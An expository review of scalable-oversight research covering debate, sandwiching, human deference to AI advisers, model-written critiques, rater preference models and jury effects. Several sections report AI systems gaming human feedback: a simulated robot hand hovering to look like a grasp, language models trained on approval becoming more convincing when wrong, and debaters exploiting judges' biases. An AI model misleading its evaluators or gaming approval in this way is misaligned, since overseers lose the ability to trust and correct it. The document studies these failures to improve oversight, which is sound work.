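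All these percentages are also averages over questions that the experimenters chose, whereas a model in training would not choose its lies at random. If one false answer in eight wins, as in the 2024 debates, training will reward whatever those winning answers have in common, and the rate may rise. That experiment is mildly reassuring on this point. As the researchers made debaters more persuasive, model judges became more accurate after debates and less accurate after consultancies, apparently because persuasion helped the honest side more. But picking the best of 16 arguments is very light optimisation compared with training a model on thousands of verdicts, and the debaters were commercial models that had already learned to prefer honest answers. Michael and colleagues raise the same doubt about their human debaters, who may have lost when arguing for false answers only because they did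 not find the best arguments.

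## Can people oversee an AI that is usually right?

In the main human tests of debate against consultancy, the consultant defended a wrong answer about half the time, so judges had little reason to trust the consultant. People who check the work of a good AI system, by contrast, know that it is usually right and have to notice the occasional wrong answer.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed the sandwiching test in 2021. It is named for the model's position between the non-experts who use it, who are worse at the task, and the experts who check the result, who are better. The non-experts may work with the model however they like, but without the experts' help or writings. This puts them in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, while the experimenters can still find out which wrong answers the non-experts accepted.

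Cotra set out the proposal in the post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. One example was whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature. In the comments, readers stressed that the experts must be completely absent from the training.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). To simplify it, they let participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and used existing answer keys in place of experts. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other came from QuALITY, the source of the stories in the debate experiments, with a five-minute limit so that nobody could read a whole story. Five people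 worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the help of a chat assistant and then another 100 without it.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model clearly beat both the model alone and people alone. They also found sensible ways to question it. Some turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation each time, which exposed inconsistencies. On the stories, they asked for a quotation containing the answer and then looked for it in the text.

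Bowman and colleagues did not think this method would be good enough for more capable systems. They told participants the right answer after each question, which nobody could do for a real overseer. They also excluded one of the five people in each of the two groups, because the excluded people scored higher alone (84 and 89 per cent) than the model, and the design requires people who know less than the model. The remaining participants became too confident. On MMLU, when their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was right 81 per cent of the time.

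### A simpler explanation

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues obtained the transcripts for *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that longer questioning was associated with worse answers on MMLU. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

This suggested that people may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose a person knows 40 per cent of the answers and defers on the others to a model that is right 75 per cent of the time. If the model's errors have nothing to do with what the person knows, their joint accuracy is

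0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.85.

The pair beats the model by ten points, although the person has never judged whether the model was right about anything. The whole gain comes from questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong, which make up 0.40 × 0.25, or 10 per cent, of the total. If the model's overall accuracy stays at 75 per cent but it gets more of those questions right, the gain shrinks:

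| Share of the person's known answers that the model also gets right | Joint accuracy | Gain over the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85% | 10 points |
| 90% | 79% | 4 points |
| 100% | 75% | None |

In the last row, the person adds nothing. But an experiment that compared people with and without the model would still show a 20-point improvement, because someone who knows 40 per cent of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would score 55 per cent alone.

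The same arithmetic fits the MMLU result well. After a correction for lucky guesses, the participants knew about 43 per cent of the answers. If they had accepted the answers the model gave when asked directly for the rest, they would have scored 75.6 per cent, close to their actual score of 75.4 per cent. The match is partly luck, because accepting the model's answers under its best prompting method would have given about 80 per cent.

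On QuALITY, the calculation with direct answers predicts 72.0 per cent, and participants reached 76.8 per cent. Recchia and colleagues also found no link on QuALITY between the length of a conversation and the accuracy of the answer. Participants could not have known the answers to questions about a story they had not read, but they could check a quotation against the text. Questioning the model may therefore have helped more on the stories than on the exam questions.

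The evidence from the transcripts is indirect even for MMLU. People presumably talk longer about questions they find hard, so longer conversations would end in wrong answers more often even if the questioning helped. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter conference version of the work, concludes only that deference probably contributed to the result.

### Harder questions and a model that is right three times in four

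To reduce the role of participants' existing knowledge, Recchia and colleagues wrote two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In their first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with the help of GPT-3.5. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants first read an argument from the model for each answer, and everyone could then question the model freely.

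Participants were right 55 per cent of the time before talking to the model and 71 per cent afterwards, a large improvement by the usual comparison. But they would have scored 75 per cent by accepting the model's direct answers, and this 4-point difference was statistically significant.

Reading both arguments made people rely less on the model's answer. Someone who started out 50 per cent confident in that answer would have ended at about 74 per cent after reading the arguments, and at about 83 per cent without them. People who read the arguments were also right more often when the model's direct answer was wrong. This is the study's most encouraging result, but it came from an exploratory analysis. The planned tests found no overall benefit, and final accuracy was 73 per cent for people who read the arguments and 69 per cent for those who did not.

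Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model changed its answer and supported the right one, so the participant didn't have to catch a mistake. In 40, the participant drew out a contradiction, pieced together useful information from several questions, or both. The researchers doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that deceives competently or is consistently mistaken.

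The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75 per cent of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received six questions from GPT-4 that they could look into. Those with the suggestions were right 73 per cent of the time and those without them 74 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Even after their research, neither group was more accurate than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4.

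Subject experts reviewed the suggestions for questions GPT-4 had answered incorrectly, and thought only 39 per cent of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Better suggestions might have helped more.

The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. One participant concluded that an answer must be correct because there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. After finding support for one claim in an answer, a participant might trust the whole answer more.

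Good research can reasonably raise someone's confidence in a particular wrong answer, but it should lower their average confidence across all wrong answers if that confidence was well judged to begin with. Participants did at least end up less confident in wrong answers than in right ones. Some of the increase in confidence may have come from people who started out too cautious about a model that was right three times in four.

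Ten other people answered the questions with web search alone and were right 73 per cent of the time. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50 and 58 per cent. The researchers did not assign this group at random, and it is too small to show that people do better without the AI's answer. But the spread in scores suggests that the choice of overseer could matter more than the help they receive.

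### What it takes to beat deference

Many experiments compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. When the model is usually right, this test is too easy, because even people who accept everything it says will do better than those without help. An oversight scheme has to beat simple deference, which catches none of the model's mistakes.

How hard this is depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose the model is right with probability m, and a person rejects a share c of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. On a two-choice question, the person improves on the model's accuracy only if

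c(1 − m) > fm.

When the model is right 75 per cent of the time, the person must therefore be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. At 95 per cent, they must be more than 19 times as likely, and at 99 per cent, more than 99 times.

Participants in the first experiment corrected the model's wrong answers at about twice the rate at which they gave up its right ones, which was below the ratio they needed. They ended with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, or 37.5 per cent. Their overall accuracy of 71 per cent implies that they gave up about 18 per cent of the model's right answers, introducing about 100 new mistakes.

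Accuracy gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one, so it may be the wrong measure for safety. If a model is right 99 per cent of the time, and a person checking it catches half of its wrong answers but also rejects 5 per cent of its right ones, overall accuracy falls to about 94.5 per cent. But if accepting a wrong answer does a hundred times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the person's checks cut the total harm by about 45 per cent. Experiments should therefore report how often people catch errors and how often they raise false alarms, as well as overall accuracy.

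Recchia and colleagues recommend open consultancy as a baseline because the adviser chooses its own answer and is usually right. They knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight scheme than with open consultancy from a frontier model.

Their findings fit a broader pattern. Recchia and colleagues summarise a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while there were gains in content creation. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better.

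Overseeing a highly capable system is a decision task in which the AI outperforms people, and tasks of this kind had the worst results in the meta-analysis. However, the meta-analysis is not direct evidence about debate or similar schemes, and the average loss disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023. It also measured overall performance rather than how often people caught serious errors.

### Criticism written by models

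A model can also help people by pointing out flaws in a piece of work. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this at OpenAI with short summaries of particular aspects of a text. Raters listed every flaw they could find, and some saw eight criticisms from a model. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had added to mislead readers.

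Raters found these planted flaws 45 per cent of the time with the model's criticisms and 27 per cent without them. The help did not noticeably lower the quality of their objections, since the writers of the misleading summaries judged 71 per cent of them valid with help and 73 per cent without. But raters made more objections with help, so valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from roughly 0.23 to 0.39.

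Saunders and colleagues also found that models could sometimes recognise a poor answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it. Larger models wrote better criticisms, but the gap between the flaws they could detect and those they could explain did not clearly narrow. A person who relies on the criticisms would miss the flaws that the model could detect but not describe.

In OpenAI's next study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors added subtle bugs to the code and recorded them, so the researchers knew which bugs a reviewer should find. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, reviewed the code for about 50 minutes per task. CriticGPT caught many more of the added bugs than these reviewers did.

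Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, so for completeness, accepting the model's review unchanged would have worked at least as well. But the contractors did remove some of its false claims. CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial objections far more often than people working alone, and people working with its help did so at a rate in between.

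The contractors often kept or deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. They were therefore useful mainly for removing false alarms, which saves programmers from chasing bugs that do not exist but does little about errors the model missed.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly unrelated to code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer along with the criticism. In 24 per cent of these cases, the second person found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without criticisms, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of answers that a first rater had called flawless. Some of this difference arises because the people given criticisms saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some may arise because they accepted invalid criticisms.

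The main tests used code known to contain bugs, so they did not measure how often people rejected sound code because of a false alarm. The researchers did not know what balance between missed bugs and false alarms would be best for training a model. They also warned that help from a critic could remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones, which training might reinforce.

### Evidence without a verdict

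Google DeepMind expects well-designed help to let people and AI together outperform either alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which describes the company's safety plans, also warns that raters who receive a persuasive explanation might always defer. Several recent trials have tested which kinds of help lead raters to defer in this way.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked answers that an AI system had extracted from documents. They worked faster with a model-written explanation or passages retrieved from the document than with the document alone, but the explanations also made them rely more on the AI's answers and notice fewer of the wrong ones. Retrieved passages were a better compromise for simple checks, while the full document may be better for complex ones.

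*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) studied 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show the same difference between the two cases.

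Expertise does not remove the problem. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system that rates teaching videos. They disagreed with 44 per cent of the errors that the researchers had planted and with 10 per cent of the correct outputs. If experts corrected every error they disagreed with, checking at these rates would improve accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 81 per cent of the time. Experts also seldom changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, revising 21 per cent where the AI was wrong and 17 per cent where it was right.

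In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) improved on always deferring to the AI by deciding in advance which cases people should judge. The task was to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7 per cent of the time, individual people 75.1 per cent and majority votes among them 80.6 per cent. The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and used how much its verdicts agreed as its confidence.

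The researchers kept the AI's verdict when agreement was above 62 per cent and used people's majority vote on the other 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and people 71.3 per cent. Combining the two gave an overall accuracy of 89.3 per cent, which rose to 91.3 per cent when people could also see the search results and quotations that the AI had collected. Adding the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict led people to rely on the AI too much.

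The gain depends on the AI being unsure when it is likely to be wrong. Its overall accuracy implies about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of these were in sentences it rated confidently. Nobody checked those sentences under this scheme, so if a system made its most serious mistakes with high confidence, people would not see them.

The best form of help also changed as raters gained practice. The search results and quotations stopped improving their accuracy, and the forms of help that pushed raters most strongly towards the AI's verdict made them less accurate.

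## Do human ratings measure what training assumes they measure?

Developers who train a model on human ratings convert raters' choices into scores using a theory of how people choose. If the theory is wrong, the model can learn the wrong thing even from careful raters. A model can also win approval without doing the task if raters misunderstand what they are rating, whether or not the theory is right. Experiments with people give some evidence of both problems, although the best-known experiment on undeserved approval turned out to have serious flaws.

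### Two theories of how raters choose

The usual theory is that people prefer whichever behaviour earns more reward while they are watching. Suppose that two clips of an agent earn total rewards of R1 and R2. The chance that a rater prefers clip 1 is then

1 / (1 + exp(R2 − R1)).

This logistic function of the difference is equivalent to the formula that Christiano, Leike and colleagues used in 2017. Equal totals give a 50 per cent chance, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of four gives 98 per cent.

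Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that people also care about where the behaviour leads. They proposed that raters respond to regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible play. When chance plays no part in the task,

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end)),

where R is the total reward in the clip and V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given position. The chance of preferring clip 1 is then

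1 / (1 + exp(regret1 − regret2)).

Suppose a van is five moves from its destination and loses one point with every move. In clip 1 it drives two squares towards the destination, and in clip 2 it drives two squares away. Both clips earn −2, so the summed-reward theory predicts that raters will split evenly. But the van ends clip 1 three moves from its destination and clip 2 seven moves away. The regret of clip 1 is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the regret of clip 2 is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret theory predicts that 98 per cent of raters will prefer clip 1. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses an example with the same totals, in which readers are also expected to prefer the better route.

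The theories can also favour opposite clips. Knox and colleagues imagine one car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher total reward, because the second loses reward for the scrape and the first has lost none so far. Most people would presumably prefer the second car's driving.

### Which theory fits people better

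To test the theories, Knox and colleagues taught Mechanical Turk workers a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move cost a dollar or two. The workers then looked at 40 to 50 pairs of short routes and chose the route they preferred in each pair. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

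They measured each theory's fit by its average log loss, which is lower when the theory gives a higher probability to what people chose. Guessing scores 0.69, while the summed-reward theory scored 0.62 and the regret theory 0.57. The regret theory typically gave the option people chose a probability of about 57 per cent, compared with about 54 per cent for summed reward. Regret fitted better, but neither theory predicted individual choices well. Among pairs with the same difference in reward, people still tended to prefer the route that left the van better placed, which is more direct evidence that total reward doesn't fully explain their choices.

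A wrong theory of how people choose between clips can badly distort what a model learns. Under the summed-reward theory, adding a constant to the reward for every move doesn't change which of two equally long clips people prefer, so a learner can't infer the constant from the ratings. But the constant can change the best strategy in a game that ends at the destination. If the learner concludes that each move earns a point when it actually loses one, it maximizes its learned reward by driving around forever.

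Knox and colleagues saw some of this problem in practice. A learner that assumed summed reward did worse than random driving when trained on their first batch of comparisons, so they collected a second batch specifically to help it. With enough data from the two batches combined, learners that assumed either summed reward or regret performed nearly perfectly. With small samples, the regret learner succeeded more often.

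The regret theory has a serious limitation for oversight, however, because it assumes that raters can recognise good play. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true of raters with less expertise, and they deliberately made the best route hard to find from most squares. A rater watching a superhuman system may have little idea what V is. They would then mark down an excellent move that looks like a detour, and the formula would treat their mistake as evidence of what they want.

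### Teaching raters to fit the formula

Another option is to change how people rate so that their ratings fit the formula better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a version of the delivery game. They showed people each route's total or regret, taught them to calculate one of these numbers, or changed the wording of the question. Control groups rated routes without this help.

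| What the researchers changed | People per group | Moved choices towards summed reward? | Moved choices towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number beside each route | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the number, then asked about the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the number, then asked about a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

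Displaying the numbers only tested whether people could be influenced, because a real developer does not know the true rewards. Teaching is more practical, but people who learned to calculate regret did not apply the method in a later game about a spaceship. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think learning a difficult calculation and then a new game tired them out. People in that group reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards. The control group's choices also fitted the regret theory fairly well already, which left less room for improvement.

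Rewording the question had small effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a statistically significant shift in choices towards summed reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not produce a significant shift towards regret. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to focus people on expected outcomes moved their choices towards regret instead.

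Getting raters to follow the formula did not always improve what a model learned from them. After people learned to add up rewards, their choices fitted the summed-reward theory much better, but a model that used this theory learned less well from their choices than from the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the theory's inability to identify the true rewards. The groups were also very small, except where the researchers displayed the numbers. The statistical tests compared individual choices, and a group of ten people made up to 500 of them, so a few unusual people could have had a large influence on the results.

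These results matter less for rating chatbot replies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most ratings of language models concern a single reply, which removes most of the difference between the theories. The difference should matter more as developers train agents on tasks with many steps. But chatbot ratings also depend partly on how someone asks for them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier findings that raters sometimes override their own judgement when they know their answers will train a system, because they want to teach it a norm. They suggest treating ratings as survey answers rather than direct observations of what people value.

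In all these experiments, people knew the true rewards and could see the whole route. The experiments could therefore show how people express a preference, but not what happens when people are wrong about what they have seen.

### The hand that seemed to grasp

An early experiment with a simulated robot hand showed that raters' mistakes can misdirect training. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training the hand to grasp an object, using people's choices between video clips. Instead of taking hold of the object, the hand learned to hover in front of it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth, which fixed the problem.

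The usual formula explains why training would favour the trick. Suppose a real grasp is worth four points more than a miss. Raters who cannot tell a false grasp from a real one will split evenly between them, and 98 per cent will prefer the false grasp to a miss. If the false grasp is also easier to learn, the agent will probably learn it first and have no reason to switch to a real one. Switching to the regret theory would not help, because the raters are wrong about what happened in the clip.

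*When Your AIs Deceive You*, a later theoretical paper, warns that training on evaluators' feedback can encourage bad behaviour if it looks better to them than it is, and gives the hand as an example. The white lines worked because the raters lacked only information about depth. Raters who can see everything relevant but do not understand it are much harder to help.

### Answers that became more convincing

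In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in language models. They trained small models to answer questions about QuALITY stories and to write programs, using an automatic substitute for human approval as the reward. For the stories, the reward came from a model trained either on verdicts about arguments for QuALITY answers or on general preferences between chatbot replies. Programs were rewarded for passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had used about two to check a program.

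People then judged the models' work from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and could consult the text. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts.

Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The evaluators also made more mistakes:

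| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it does not simply reflect a change in which questions the model missed. Lazy evaluators do not explain the results either, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models' remaining errors misled people far less often.

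Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these results, which had seemed to show that ordinary training on approval teaches models to mislead people. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major faults in the training. The program cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the story, so they could reward answers only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98 per cent of the time.

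They then corrected the set-up for the general reward model. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. When they cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. In their repeat of the original training, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but here it did not. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but probably does not fully explain the original pattern.

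Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that shortening text is common in training software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They had also kept the story from the reward model on purpose, to represent raters who have no time to check a long document. This would be fair to study, but Chandna and colleagues say the original paper never mentioned it. A reader of the paper would have thought the model had a reasonable chance to learn the right answers.

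The result about programs holds up better, although the training also cut off around a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. The critics would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect. They also accept in general that optimising for approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

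The human measurements still stand. People accepted more wrong answers from these models after training, so the experiment shows what can happen when a reward depends on persuasiveness and hardly at all on truth. It does not show how often this happens in normal training. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unclear whether the 28 per cent of answers that their corrected model still got wrong had become more convincing.

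### Rhetoric in a debate

Debate is supposed to protect judges from persuasive errors, because an opponent can point them out. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, tested how well this works when one side uses rhetoric aimed at a known human bias, such as anchoring. Language models wrote debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In each altered debate, a model rewrote one side's arguments using one of four rhetorical techniques and left the other side's unchanged. Debaters could not invent facts. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and chose a suspect.

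The changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2). In an evenly balanced debate, a side would therefore win about 59 per cent of the time if it used the techniques and 41 per cent if its opponent did. The researchers altered the honest side as often as the dishonest one, so the techniques favoured whichever side used them rather than falsehood in particular.

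The estimated effects of the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, and at most 80 people saw each technique. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that the techniques work as a group, but very little evidence about which ones work best.

Liu and colleagues had six language models judge every altered debate, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6-point effect was therefore measured on debates selected for their effect on model judges, and rhetoric in general may well have less effect. But training a debater to win debates scored by a model of the judge would involve similar selection, repeated many more times. The study did not test whether models learn such techniques in training, because the researchers told them to use the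 techniques.

People who noticed the rhetoric seemed less affected by it. Only 30 per cent of participants correctly identified the altered side, and 48 per cent of them chose it, compared with 63 per cent of the others. But participants tried to identify it after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who gave other explanations. Directing judges towards such evidence might help, but careful readers may just be more likely both to mention it and to be right.

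Speaking order seemed to matter even more than rhetoric. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But every debate about a given story used the same order, and the honest side spoke first for two of the four stories. If those two stories were easier, that could explain the difference even if order had no effect. A new study could easily settle this by using both orders for every story.

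### Allowing for mistakes in unknown places

Asking people the same question several times does not correct systematic errors, which are wrong in a predictable direction. AISI lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the possible causes. Training can also make rare errors common. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that the mistakes left after optimisation will mainly be those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

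*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, UK AISI, 2025) proposes a way to make debate tolerate some of these errors. It assumes that judges are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice tries to prove a claim, and Bob tries to refute it. Before they begin, Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable, and whenever one of these comes up, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive that many errors, wherever they occur.

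This is a demanding test. Suppose there are a million equally likely questions and ε is 1 per cent, so Bob can mark 10,000 of them. If Alice's argument depends on 50 human answers, he can replace them all. One commenter similarly worried that the questions relevant to any one claim may be such a tiny share of all questions that Bob can always overrule them all.

The result depends heavily on whether the 1 per cent is a share of the questions people normally face or of those that reach the judge once debaters have trained to win. Judges might be right about 99 per cent of everyday questions, while trained debaters bring them mostly questions from the remaining 1 per cent. A low error rate on everyday questions would then offer no protection. Counting only the questions that come up in debate avoids this problem and gives Bob fewer opportunities to overrule the judge. But it requires judges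 to be right about nearly all the questions debaters choose to put to them, which is much harder to believe.

Bob also cannot list all the questions he wants to mark. Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start, an idea borrowed from cross-examination. Anyone can then ask Cliff whether a given question is on the list, and ask about random questions to check that he does not mark too many. But Cliff would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving was not sure how to avoid this.

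Another commenter pointed out that ε is also hard to measure, because many of the questions have no known answer to compare with the judge's. One reply was that teams of experts with plenty of time could sometimes provide better answers. Another was to raise ε until the system stopped being useful and then lower it a little, which the person who suggested it admitted "isn't amazing". That method would show how much error a useful system could tolerate, but not how much judges make.

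### When a jury helps

Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer a single judge towards questions the judge gets wrong. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes letting a jury of people decide each debate, because jurors may have different weaknesses. If the jurors share a weakness, however, a jury can make matters worse.

The basic mathematics comes from the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. Suppose that three jurors decide independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time. Their majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

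0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

The jury is right 78.4 per cent of the time, which is better than any one juror. If each juror is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352.

The jury is now right 35.2 per cent of the time, less often than a single juror. Adding jurors makes both effects stronger. With eleven, the figures are about 92 and 25 per cent.

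A real jury may do well on some questions and badly on others. Suppose that jurors are right 90 per cent of the time on three fifths of the questions and 40 per cent of the time on the rest, where they share a misconception. Each juror is still right 70 per cent of the time overall. A majority of three is right 97.2 per cent of the time on the easier questions and 35.2 per cent on the others, or 72.4 per cent overall. The jury is then only 2.4 points more accurate than a single juror, compared with about eight points when jurors were equally good at every question. If debaters can steer every dispute towards the misconception, the jury is less accurate than a single judge. Carro and colleagues also worry that advanced AI systems may learn to exploit people's prior beliefs and biases.

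The accuracy of each juror is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the jury. Three jurors who are each wrong on 30 of 100 questions make 90 mistakes in total. If no two of them are ever wrong about the same question, the majority is always right. But if exactly two jurors are wrong every time a mistake occurs, the majority is wrong on 45 questions, which is worse than any one juror.

There is some evidence that human evaluators share mistakes. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, two people's verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the program worked. If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation between two people would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The evaluators therefore often made the same mistakes, perhaps because they ran similar simple tests. A larger panel of these students would still have agreed that many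 of the broken programs worked.

Researchers have measured this effect more thoroughly in panels of language models. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much the share of wrong votes varies by chance when K judges each have an error rate of ε and their errors have an average correlation of ρ:

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

Averaging nine judges cuts the error variance to a ninth of a single judge's if their errors are uncorrelated, but does not reduce it at all if their errors are perfectly correlated. At a correlation of about 0.44, nine judges reduce it only as much as two independent judges would. The best of ten three-model juries in *SLMJury* was right 89.61 per cent of the time, just 0.06 percentage points better than the best single model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single model did better than the whole panel, because the other models were mostly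 less accurate and made the same errors.

Human juries may do better than this if their members have different training and beliefs. But *SLMJury* points out that choosing judges whose errors differ requires knowing which questions each judge gets wrong, and nobody knows this when the panel is in use. Researchers could measure people's errors in advance on questions with known answers. This would help only if the judges' mistakes also differed from one another's on the questions debaters later gave them.

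## Do results from human experiments carry over to superhuman systems?

Researchers can measure how often people misjudge arguments today, but developers want to know how often the same people would misjudge arguments from a system that reasons better than they do and was trained to win their approval. Human experiments differ from that situation in four main ways, which do not all bias the results in the same direction.

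### Hidden texts instead of superior ability

In the story debates, the debaters' main advantage over the judge was that they had read the story. Showing the judge the right passage closes this information gap. A superhuman adviser would also reason better than the judge, and this ability gap can remain after the judge has seen everything, because someone who cannot follow a proof gains little from having all of it.

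Experiments that rely on an information gap therefore probably make debate look better than it would be with superhuman systems. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* supports this with experiments on model judges. Debate improved on the judge's unaided answers when the judge could not see the source text, but it gave weaker judges little or no advantage when the judge and debaters saw the same material.

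Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no source text hidden from the judges, and their human judges reached only 58 per cent accuracy. The questions also differed from those in the story debates, so the lack of a hidden text may not explain the low accuracy. The researchers wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them, and they warn that the results may not extend to complex tasks.

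### Debaters who cannot search or copy themselves

A model can do several things that people can't. It can write hundreds of arguments, try them on a copy of the judge and submit the best one. It can debate an exact copy of itself, which keeps the two sides equal. It can also be restored to an earlier saved state to answer questions.

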